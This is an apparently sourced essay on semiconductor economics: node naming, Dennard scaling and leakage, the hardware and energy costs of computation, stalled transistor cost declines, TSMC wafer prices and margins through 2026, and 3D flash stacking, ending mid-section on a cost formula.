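# The cost of computing after transistors stop shrinking: cheaper gates, energy limits, and the trade between speed and number of operations

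## Gates, feature sizes and what a computation costs

A digital computer works by switching very small electronic circuits on and off. The cost of a computation therefore depends on the price of those circuits, how often each one does something useful, and how much energy each use turns into heat. For about half a century, the price fell mainly because manufacturers made the circuits smaller, which also made them faster and reduced their energy use. Starting in the early 2000s, shrinking the circuits no longer reliably brought all three benefits.

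The basic part of a processor is the transistor, a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on a control electrode determines whether current can flow between two other terminals. The switch is on above a certain level, the threshold voltage, and off, or nearly off, below it. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit that computes one elementary logical function. A NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Every larger circuit in a processor, including those that add two numbers, consists of gates feeding other gates. An operation here means one use of one gate. People usually rate computers by floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which takes many gate operations.

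Nearly all chips today use a circuit style called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which pairs two kinds of transistor. One kind connects a gate's output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground, and the two never conduct at the same time except briefly during switching. A CMOS gate therefore draws much power only while its output is changing, whereas older styles drew power all the time. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the switch to CMOS in the 1980s cut the energy per function more than tenfold.

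### Feature size, and why node names do not measure it

Chipmakers print circuits on discs of silicon, called wafers, by projecting patterns of light onto them. The smallest dimension they can pattern reliably is called the feature size, and each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) describes the traditional step from one node to the next, in which feature size fell by 30 percent. Each circuit element then took up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fitted on the same silicon. If a square centimetre of finished silicon still cost about the same, each transistor cost about half as much, which is roughly what happened for decades.

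The name of a node used to give this dimension. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number matched both half the spacing of the finest wires and the length of the transistor's control electrode. (Engineers also call this electrode a gate, so "gate length" does not refer to the size of a logic gate.) The number stopped matching these dimensions in the mid-1990s, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense*. Transistors at the 130 nm node had gate lengths of 70 nm. By 2011, gate lengths could be larger than the node's name suggested, with Intel's 22 nm node having gate lengths of 26 nm. Mark Bohr of Intel admitted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* that he could not point to the one dimension that was 32 nm.

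Current process names are even further from the real dimensions. The name of Intel's 18A process suggests 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm, yet Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the distance from one transistor's control electrode to the next as 50 nm. The figure for TSMC's N3, nominally a "3 nm" process, is 45 nm, so the process with the smaller nominal size has the wider spacing. Smaller node names are therefore poor evidence that gates are still shrinking. The real dimensions have kept shrinking, but slowly, and Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's technology roadmap, told Samuel Moore in 2020 that he expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029.

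### Moore's law

Moore's law was originally about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, though people often take it to say that computers double in speed every couple of years. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one by spreading the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Past some point, though, a crowded chip is so likely to contain a fatal defect that the cost per working component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965. This number, the "complexity for minimum component costs", was doubling every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

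The first version of Moore's law forecast cheaper components without relying on smaller feature sizes. The tolerances of 1965 already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 of them would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The obstacles were mostly yield and engineering effort.

Shrinking became the main source of gains later. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by then he attributed about half of the doubling to smaller components and larger chips and the rest to cleverer packing, and he thought the packing gains were nearly used up.

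### Switching energy and Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors brought a second benefit, which depends on where a gate's energy goes. A gate's output is a length of wire leading to the control electrodes of the next gates, and together these hold electric charge. Their capacitance, C, is the charge it takes to raise them by one volt. When the output goes from 0 to 1, the power supply delivers a charge of CV at its voltage V, and so gives up an energy of CV². Half of that ends up stored on the wire. The other half has already become heat in the transistor through which the charge flowed. When the output goes back to 0, the stored half drains to ground and becomes heat as well. The switching energy is therefore

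$$E_{\text{switch}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} C V^2$$

for each transition. With a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and a supply of one volt this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is still some 170,000 times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release.

In the formula, energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. The formula does not include speed, so an ordinary gate that switches half as often at the same voltage wastes just as much energy per switch.

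Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor κ and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. Capacitance and switching delay each fall by a factor of κ. Switching energy, which is proportional to CV², falls by κ³. Each gate switches κ times as often, so its power falls by κ², and since its area also falls by κ², the heat per square millimetre does not change. To check this, they built transistors at two scales, a factor of five apart, and the measured curves of current against voltage were much the same once they rescaled the axes by five.

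In practice κ was about 1.4 per node, so each new generation fit twice as many gates on the same area of silicon, and each gate ran 1.4 times as fast, with no increase in total power or cooling. The right-hand column below shows the effect of the same shrink if the voltage stays constant.

| Change per node (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
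| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per transition | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Heat per unit area at full speed | × 1 | × 2 |

### Leakage, and the end of faster clocks

The industry moved into the right-hand column in the early 2000s because of leakage, the power an idle gate draws while its supply is on. An "off" transistor holds electrons back with an energy barrier, but electrons at any temperature above absolute zero have a spread of energies, and a few always get over. Their number depends exponentially on the height of the barrier, which the threshold voltage sets. The National Research Council explains that leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The scale of this effect is set by the thermal voltage kT/q, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and does not fall when transistors get smaller. Dennard and colleagues had already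 reported that this part of a transistor's behaviour failed to scale.

Leakage was not a problem for a long time, because threshold voltages started at around 800 millivolts, where it is negligible, and could fall a long way before it mattered. But leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, so a fall from 800 to 200 millivolts multiplies it by about a million. By the 130 nm and 90 nm nodes, leakage had become a significant share of a chip's power.

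The threshold voltage could not go much lower, and this limited how far the supply voltage could fall, because a gate's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that from the mid-1990s the supply had tracked feature size at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, which means 5 volts at half a micrometre and 1.3 volts at 130 nm. If that rule had held down to the 22 nm node, the supply would have been about 0.2 volts, hardly more than the threshold. Designers now had to optimise the two voltages together. A higher threshold cuts leakage but slows the gate, and restoring the speed takes a higher supply voltage, which increases switching energy. Total power is lowest when leakage is around 30 percent of switching power, so a well-designed chip may leak noticeably.

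Processor designers had meanwhile let power use rise. Under Dennard's rules, clock speed could rise by a factor of 1.4 per generation. Horowitz and colleagues found that it had roughly doubled each generation, because designers also did less work in each clock cycle, and that power per unit area had risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s. Processors were reaching the limit of air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts. Clock speeds stalled around 2003–2004, and Flamm notes that until about 2017 the fastest processor Intel had shipped ran at 4 gigahertz.

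Transistors still got cheaper, and manufacturers used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. The reason was largely energy efficiency. According to the National Research Council, after adjusting for better manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the much older i486 but drew 23 times the power, so each instruction used about 4 times the energy. Several modest cores can do more work per joule than one very fast core if the work can be divided among them.

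More cores did not remove the heat problem, however. Flamm describes the prospect of "dark silicon", parts of a chip that must stay off at any given moment because running everything at full speed would overheat it. The chip's owner would have paid for more gates than could run at once.

### The two parts of the cost of an operation

Buying a gate and running it are different expenses, and it helps to write them down separately. Let R be the hardware rental, the cost of owning a gate for one second, which is its purchase price and upkeep spread over its working life. Let s be its speed in operations per second, p the price of a joule (including the equipment that delivers power and carries the heat away), and E the energy per operation. Then

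$$\text{cost of one operation} = \frac{R}{s} + pE.$$

The first term falls as the gate runs faster, because each second of ownership covers more operations. The second term is nearly constant for an ordinary gate at a fixed voltage. But leakage consumes energy every second, even when the gate is idle, so its share of E rises as the gate slows down, just as rental per operation does.

An example with round numbers shows how the balance between hardware and energy costs can shift. Suppose a gate costs a millionth of a dollar to buy and lasts 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years. Ignoring upkeep, its rental is 10⁻¹⁴ dollars per second. It performs 10⁸ operations per second, each using 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, and electricity costs 3 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per joule, or about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Now suppose the price of the gate falls a thousandfold and nothing else changes.

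| Cost per operation, in dollars | Gate at 10⁻⁶ dollars | Gate at 10⁻⁹ dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rental | 1.0 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Energy | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Total | 1.15 × 10⁻²² | 1.51 × 10⁻²³ |

Rental makes up 87 percent of the total cost of computation with the expensive gate, while energy makes up 99 percent with the cheap one. Making the gate a thousand times cheaper therefore makes computation less than eight times cheaper, and making gates free would cut the remaining cost by less than one percent.

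Both prices are plausible. IEEE Spectrum put the cost of a single transistor in 2015 at about a nanodollar. The buyer of a finished computer also pays for packaging, memory, design and the seller's margin, so the price per gate is much higher than the manufacturing cost. This is one reason a real machine can belong in the left-hand column even though its transistors alone seem cheap enough for the right-hand one.

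Can gates keep getting cheaper once they stop getting smaller? If they can, but the energy used per operation reaches a limit, how much cheaper does computation become? The economist Robin Hanson connects these questions in *Slowing Computer Gains*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that we will eventually have to use part of the benefit of better gates to run them more slowly.

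## What has happened to the cost of a gate as shrinking slowed

Manufacturers have been shrinking gates more slowly for over a decade, so there is already some record of what this does to costs. To read it, it helps to split the manufacturing cost of a transistor into two factors, as Flamm does:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{silicon area}}{\text{transistor}}$$

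"Good" silicon means chips that work, so a factory that scraps fewer chips lowers the cost per unit of good area even if transistors stay the same size. Shrinking lowers the area per transistor. A gate is a few transistors, so its cost also depends on the cost per unit of good area and the area per transistor. The formula leaves out packaging and testing.

### How shrinking made transistors cheaper

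As long as good silicon costs the same per unit area, each new node halves the cost of a transistor. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years, so the cost fell 21 percent a year (a yearly factor of the cube root of one half, or 0.79). From the mid-1990s, new nodes came every two years, after SEMATECH, an American research consortium, had sponsored a shared roadmap so that the makers of lithography machines, materials and factory equipment would all be ready at the same time. The cost then fell almost 30 percent a year (a yearly factor of the square root of one half, or 0.71).

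Silicon cost the same throughout, even though each node needs more processing steps and more expensive machines. The cost of processing a square centimetre rose by 5.5 percent a year between 1983 and 1998, according to an estimate that Flamm cites, but better yields offset part of the increase and larger wafers offset much of the rest. Many steps in a chip factory, such as depositing or etching a film, treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer costs less to process per square centimetre. Intel moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, at its 130 nm node, around 2002.

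In 2005 Intel expected the next increase in wafer size, to 450 mm, to come with the 22 nm node and lower the cost per area again. But Intel started 22 nm production in 2012 without the larger wafers, and the industry's most advanced chips are still made on 300 mm wafers. Processing costs kept rising, with no increase in wafer size to offset them.

Intel gave its investors a version of Flamm's identity in 2015, with every quantity set to 1 at the 130 nm node to hide the actual costs:

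| Node (first product) | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm (2002) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm (2004) | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm (2006) | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm (2008) | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm (2010) | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm (2012) | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm (2014) | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Up to 22 nm, the area per transistor fell by 38 percent at each node rather than the traditional 50, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become more complicated and took up more room. A transistor still became about nine times cheaper in twelve years, but it would have become more than twenty times cheaper if processing costs had stayed level.

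The two-year cycle of new process generations ended at 14 nm. By late 2017, Intel did not expect to sell 10 nm processors before the end of 2018, about four years after its first 14 nm processors.

### The dispute over 28 nm

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, the chief executive of MonolithIC 3D, published an analysis concluding that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. Milind Shah of Google came to the same conclusion in a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting. Costs used to fall to about 0.7 times their previous level with each generation. Or-Bach quotes Shah as saying that this stalled at 28 nm and that costs have been flat from one generation to the next. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes Shah's chart of the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm, which shows the cost level or rising. Or-Bach's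 company develops chips with stacked layers of circuits, so he has a commercial interest in the end of ordinary shrinking. Google, which designs its own AI chips and pays other companies to make them, has less of one.

Other buyers had been complaining about costs since about 2012. Flamm found that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but have foundries (contract manufacturers) make them, had all said publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years. In 2015 even a seller, Samsung's director of foundry marketing, said that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm and would keep going up.

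Memory prices also suggest a slowdown. South Korean export prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2011, then hardly changed for five years. Processor prices are harder to interpret. The official American index fell by around 50 percent a year in the late 1990s and by only 3 percent a year between 2011 and 2015. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argued that this index relied on Intel's list prices, which no longer reflected what customers paid, and they estimated that quality-adjusted prices were still falling by about 40 percent a year up to 2012. Flamm tested their explanation against the retail prices of 163 Intel processors and found no change after 2006 in how retail prices followed list prices. But Intel was also working to raise its profit margins from about 2010, so even an accurate price index would be a poor guide to what its transistors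 cost to make.

The main evidence against a stall is Intel's own cost figures, but the sets it gave in 2012 and 2015 disagree. In the 2012 figures, a transistor at 22 nm cost 11 percent of what it had cost at 90 nm. In the 2015 figures, it cost 26 percent. The 2012 figures show the decline slowing from around 30 percent a year to 18 percent after the 45 nm node, while the 2015 figures show a decline of between 12 and 19 percent a year, fastest at the newest node. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of density, from the transistors on actual chips to a theoretical figure that may ignore some of the space taken by wiring. He is also puzzled that area per transistor falls by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. I would not rely on these figures for the rate of decline, but they are reasonable evidence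 that Intel's cost per transistor was still falling in 2014.

*Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports an IEDM keynote in which Greg Yeric of ARM Research challenged the evidence for rising costs. Yeric pointed out that the charts showing costs rising after 28 nm all came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which relied on a model. Foundries do not publish price lists, so a dozen similar charts could amount to one estimate copied a dozen times. He added that people had often declared Moore's law dead based on early data from a new node, before factories had learned to make it well. This is a good objection to the charts of 2014 and 2015, but it applies much less to Samsung's statement about its own costs, or to Shah, who was speaking when several of the nodes after 28 nm had been in production for years.

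Part of the disagreement comes from fixed costs. To print a chip, a manufacturer needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Flamm gives $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at 130 nm and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm, where processing one wafer costs roughly $6,000 to $10,000. Suppose a set costs $14 million:

| Wafers printed with one set of masks | Mask cost per wafer |
|---|---|
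| 100,000 | $140 |
| 5,000 | $2,800 |
| 500 | $28,000 |

Masks add little to the cost of a chip in a long production run, but in a short run they cost several times as much as making the wafers. Design costs have the same effect, and they rose from under $30 million for an advanced chip at 90 nm to about $270 million at 16/14 nm. Intel could spread these costs widely because it was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year and could make scores of models from one design. In Yeric's own chart, the cost per transistor still falls for a product that sells 100 million units, but it falls much less for one that sells 300,000.

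Volume makes the two sets of claims less contradictory than they look, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Nvidia and Qualcomm are large customers. After 28 nm, the largest producers could still get somewhat cheaper transistors from a new node, but many foundry customers got no reduction. For most of the industry, the cost of a transistor no longer fell by 20 to 30 percent a year.

### Densities and wafer prices in 2026

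TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had about 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025, so its processes are the best guide to the current state of the technology. After N2 (nominally 2 nm), its process names switch to angstroms, as in A16 and A14. The figures below come from TSMC's technology page, its announcements of A14 (TSMC, 2025) and A13 (TSMC, 2026), and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

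| Process | Compared with | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | N3E | 1.15× chip, 1.2× logic | 2026 (N2: 2025) |
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× chip | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× logic | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2× chip, 1.23× logic | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× logic | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | higher, no figure given | 2029 |

"Chip density" is the density of a typical mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM (the fast memory on a processor) and 20 percent analogue circuits. It grows more slowly than logic density partly because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. N2 fits 38.1 megabits of SRAM on a square millimetre, according to Lammers, against 32 for the N5 generation, a gain of 19 percent over two full nodes.

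A14 is due three years after N2, the same interval as between nodes in the 1980s, but it will increase density by a factor of 1.2, whereas a new node then doubled it. If an A14 wafer cost the same as an N2 wafer, a transistor would become 17 percent cheaper over the three years, or 6 percent a year, compared with 21 percent a year in the earlier period. The fall would be slow even at that constant wafer cost, and wafers are still getting more expensive.

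It is uncertain how much more newer wafers cost, because the available figures are press reports. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* (2025) lists the rumoured prices: $2,000 for a 90 nm wafer in 2004, $3,000 at 28 nm in 2014, $10,000 for N7, $16,000 for N5, $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, and $30,000 for N2. On these figures, the price rose by only half between 90 nm and 28 nm, then tenfold between 28 nm and N2. Transistor density would have had to rise tenfold between 28 nm and N2 to keep the price per transistor constant. TSMC does not comment on prices, and large customers such as Apple probably pay less than others.

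There are two rival accounts of the step to N2, which PhoneArena sets side by side. In one, the wafer goes from $20,000 for 3 nm to $30,000 for N2, an increase of 50 percent. In the other, 3 nm wafers already sell for $25,000 to $27,000, so that $30,000 is only 10 to 20 percent more. The increase in chip density was a little over 15 percent, according to Yeap and Lin's technical description of N2. Dividing the change in price by the change in density gives the change in price per transistor:

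| Increase in wafer price | Calculation | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30 | 30% higher |
| 20% | 1.20 / 1.15 = 1.04 | 4% higher |
| 10% | 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96 | 4% lower |

Logic gates do slightly better than this average. At 1.2 times the logic density, the three results become 25 percent higher, unchanged, and 8 percent lower.

At the rumoured price of $45,000 per wafer, a transistor made on A16 would cost about 36 percent more than one made on N2, even if A16 fits the full 1.10 times as many transistors in the same area. This comparison is not a fair test of shrinking, because much of the extra processing in A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which mainly helps large AI chips that draw a lot of current.

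### Prices are not costs

A foundry's price includes its profit, and TSMC's profit has been growing. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of production, was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5 percent a year earlier. For every $100 of chips it sold, TSMC therefore spent about $34 on production, down from about $40 a year earlier. Because demand for AI chips is so strong, part of any recent increase in wafer prices is likely to be margin.

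N2 was much less profitable at that stage. TSMC (2026) told investors in July that the start of 2 nm production would lower the company's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points that quarter, and N2 turned out to be 8 percent of sales. Such a small share could lower the average that much only if N2's own margin was about 20 to 30 percent. An N2 wafer would then have cost about 70 to 80 percent of its selling price to make, compared with about 30 percent for TSMC's other products. That cost should fall as the new factories fill up and yields improve, which is Yeric's point about early data.

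The rumoured price is consistent with TSMC's accounts. The company shipped 4.476 million wafers in the quarter for $46.7 billion, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), or about $10,400 per wafer across all nodes, including packaging. N2 accounted for about $3.7 billion of that revenue. At $30,000 per wafer, that is roughly 42,000 wafers a month, which is plausible given a reported capacity target of 30,000 a month for the end of 2025. At $24,000 it would be 52,000 a month, which is also plausible, so the accounts can't be used to tell which reported price is right.

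Competitors' prices vary for reasons that have little to do with technology. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus, a new foundry, plans to sell 2 nm-class wafers for around $20,000 from 2027. That is a third less than the rumoured TSMC price, but Rapidus still has to win customers. Established foundries are meanwhile charging more for old technology. TSMC plans to raise prices by 5 to 10 percent from 2027, including by up to 10 percent at 28 nm, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*, which cites the costs of materials, equipment and overseas plants. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that chip designers in Taiwan have begun to receive notices of increases. A 28 nm wafer holds no more transistors than it did a decade ago, so its buyers will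 pay more per gate.

The best recent attempt to estimate cost rather than price is a model in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, by the analyst Bajarin (2026). In this model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and about $11 at A16, with little change up to N3E and a rise afterwards. One reason for the rise is that factories have become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion to build at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, in part because chipmakers can reuse less of their old equipment. Bajarin is more confident of the upward slope than of the exact level. Wafer prices are among the model's inputs, so its estimates still include some of the foundry's profit. The model also describes very large chips, which lose the most to defects, and a small phone chip would cost less per transistor. Together, the model and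 the price reports suggest that the cost of a transistor at the newest nodes is somewhere between roughly flat and rising by a third or more per node.

### Cheaper operations without cheaper gates

People who buy AI chips have nevertheless been getting much more computing for their money. The research group Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent), or doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives this as the current rate. If transistors were not getting cheaper, something else must have caused the improvement.

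One possible explanation is narrower number formats. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs far fewer gates than one that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, so a chip can do more operations per second if the software tolerates less precision. Epoch AI largely removes this effect by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The 49 percent therefore comes mostly from sources other than narrower formats, and a count of raw operations in the narrowest format available would have risen faster. When Epoch AI held the format at 16 bits, the performance of a chip (not its performance per dollar) grew by 36 percent a year.

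Specialised circuits made a large difference over a longer period. A tensor core uses most of its gates to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores raised performance about tenfold on top of the underlying trend. Counted in bits, the shorter numbers account for a factor of two and the specialised units for a factor of five.

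Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. The P100 had no tensor cores. If they account for a factor of five, a factor of about seven is left for all other improvements over nine years, or roughly 25 percent a year. This division is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the long-run gain came from adding tensor cores, which designers can do only once.

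Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation. Both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm-class process, so very little of the jump can have come from smaller or cheaper transistors. Changes in design and packaging contributed more, such as joining two large chips in one package to make a Blackwell processor.

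The seller's profit also greatly affects these numbers. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Measured this way, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 delivers 2.3 times. Some of the difference is Nvidia's margin. Bajarin puts gross margins on graphics processors in the mid-70 percent range, and at 75 percent a chip that sells for $26,000 costs $6,500 to make. Stronger competition could therefore make operations considerably cheaper for buyers even if the cost of a gate stayed the same.

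Packaging will probably contribute more from now on. SemiWiki reports a projection that the number of computing transistors in one of TSMC's advanced packages will grow by up to 48 times between 2024 and 2029. The density gains of N2 and A14 multiply to about 1.4, so most of that growth must come from putting more silicon in each package. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once. For 2028 it plans packages 14 times as large as that area, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. The customer pays for all of this silicon, and the benefit of the larger package is faster communication between the chips, which reduces the time they spend waiting for data.

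The time hardware spends waiting greatly affects the cost of useful work, but Epoch's 49 percent does not capture it because it uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of raw capacity was doing about 1.8 times as much useful work. In the cost formula from the previous section, this resembles an increase in s, the number of operations a gate performs per second. It spreads the same hardware rental over more work.

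## Whether gates can keep getting cheaper at a fixed size

Suppose shrinking ends, and a logic gate takes up the same area of silicon from then on. The area per transistor in Flamm's identity is then constant, unless manufacturers put gates on top of one another. With n layers of gates, the cost of making one working gate is

$$\text{cost per gate} = \frac{P(n)\,a}{n\,Y(n)}$$

Here a is the area of one gate, P(n) is the cost of processing a unit of wafer area with n layers, and Y(n) is the fraction of gates that end up in working chips. If a does not change, the cost of making a gate can fall only if processing gets cheaper, the number of layers grows faster than the processing cost, or yield improves. Keeping hardware in use for longer lowers the hardware rental, though not the cost of making a gate.

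Under the formula, a second layer makes gates cheaper only if P(2)/Y(2) is less than twice P(1)/Y(1). The added layer must therefore cost less than the first, including the cost of the chips it ruins.

### Cheaper processing

Two older sources of savings are nearly used up. One is the move to larger wafers, which has gone no further than 300 mm. A SemiWiki cost analysis from when 14 nm was new compares the same logic process on two wafer sizes. A 200 mm wafer cost $1,203 to process and a 300 mm wafer $1,936, or $3.83 and $2.74 per square centimetre, a saving of 28 percent.

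The other source was busier machines. An industry survey in 1995 found that, on average, only 30 percent of a machine's capacity ended up as sellable wafers. By 2003 the average was 40 percent, and by the time of SemiWiki's analysis the share ranged from around 50 to over 70 percent. Going from 50 to 70 percent lets the same machines produce 1.4 times as many sellable wafers. Factories do not aim for 100 percent because wafers would then take too long to get through the factory.

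Better lithography can still save money at a fixed feature size by removing steps. The older generation of machines could not print lines closer together than about 80 nm in one exposure. For finer patterns, manufacturers split the design over several masks and exposed and etched the wafer once for each. A spacing of about 60 nm took two masks, and about 40 nm took four. A machine with finer resolution prints the same pattern in one exposure. The newest type, High-NA EUV, uses extreme ultraviolet light and wider optics. In IBM's *What is a nanostack?*, the researcher Griselda Bonilla says it can print wires 16 nm apart in a single step, where existing machines need many error-prone steps. Whether this lowers the cost of a wafer depends on the price of the machine.

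More radical ways of printing chips are further off. At least one new company is promoting X-rays. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* points out that the industry has already considered and rejected X-rays twice. That is a reason for caution, though the alternatives were cheaper then. Until such a company sells wafers, its promised savings are only targets. Electron beams can draw a pattern without a mask, but they are far too slow for mass production, so researchers are trying to write with thousands of beams at once. Maskless writing would help most with chips that sell in small numbers.

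Automating factories further would save only a limited amount on wages, because automation had already reduced direct labour per wafer when SemiWiki made its comparison. A factory with no staff would therefore have to save mainly by keeping its machines busier, and there is little room left to do that. The savings could be much larger if automation also made the machines cheaper to build.

### Yield and useful life

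SemiWiki put mature yields above 90 percent, and factories were reaching them within about six months. Raising yield from 90 to 100 percent would lower the cost of a working chip by only a tenth. Eliminating defects saves more on large chips, because each defect ruins more silicon. Ohara (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, gives the example of a 20 by 30 mm chip made with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A wafer holds 93 of these chips and 53 work, so improving yield could reduce the cost per working chip by at most 43 percent.

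Using factory equipment for longer can also save money. Bajarin's estimate of the cost of building an N2 factory works out to $9,300 to $10,000 per wafer when spread over five years at full output. Spreading it over ten years would halve that, ignoring interest and repairs. The saving would be about a fifth of the cost of making an N2 wafer in mid-2026, which was $21,000 to $24,000 judging by TSMC's margins. Chipmakers buy new machines largely because new nodes need them, so equipment should stay in use longer once nodes stop changing.

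Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same money and power, not because the old ones have worn out. Splitting Infinity predicts that owners will keep the same hardware for decades once chips stop improving. This would lower the yearly cost of a chip, but interest limits the saving. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a chip that lasts 3.2 years costs its owner about 35 percent of its price each year, and one that lasts 32 years costs about 6 percent. A tenfold longer life therefore lowers the yearly cost by a factor of about 5.5. Even a chip that lasted forever would cost 5 percent of its price each year in interest, so the yearly cost could not fall by more than a factor of seven from that of the 3.2-year chip.

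### Flash memory: one etch for hundreds of layers

Stacking has already made flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, much cheaper without shrinking its cells. Each cell holds data as trapped electric charge. Manufacturers shrank the cells until neighbouring ones began to interfere, then switched to vertical stacks, in which the cells could be larger again. According to SemiWiki, Toshiba's memory business, now Kioxia, was the first to propose the idea, under the name BiCS, for "bit cost scalable".

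To build a stack, the manufacturer coats the whole wafer with hundreds of alternating films of two materials. It then etches deep, narrow holes through all the films and fills each hole with a charge-trapping layer and a tube of silicon. Finally, it replaces one of the two materials with metal, which leaves a memory cell wherever a hole crosses a metal film. A single etch therefore creates a whole column of cells. More layers need more coating and a deeper etch, but hardly any more patterning. The 2020 cost model in SemiWiki's *Economics in the 3D Era* projects that the number of masks rises 1.7 times, from 42 in 2017 to 73 in 2025, while the number of layers rises 8.5 times, from 60 to 512. The forecast of 512 layers was too high, but the relation between masks and layers matters more here.

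Kioxia has compared this with memory that manufacturers build one layer at a time, such as 3D XPoint, a product of Intel and Micron. Cutress (2019), in *Kioxia*, gives inputs that reproduce the company's curves closely. For flash, an extra layer adds 5 percent of the cost of a single-layer device, with almost no loss of area or yield. For layer-by-layer memory it adds 30 percent, and each layer also loses 2 percent of the area and 6 percent of the yield, or about 8 percent together. If f is the share of the cost that all layers have in common, v the share that each layer adds and l the loss per added layer, a simple formula for the cost per bit relative to one layer is

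$$\frac{f + n v}{n\,(1-l)^{\,n-1}}$$

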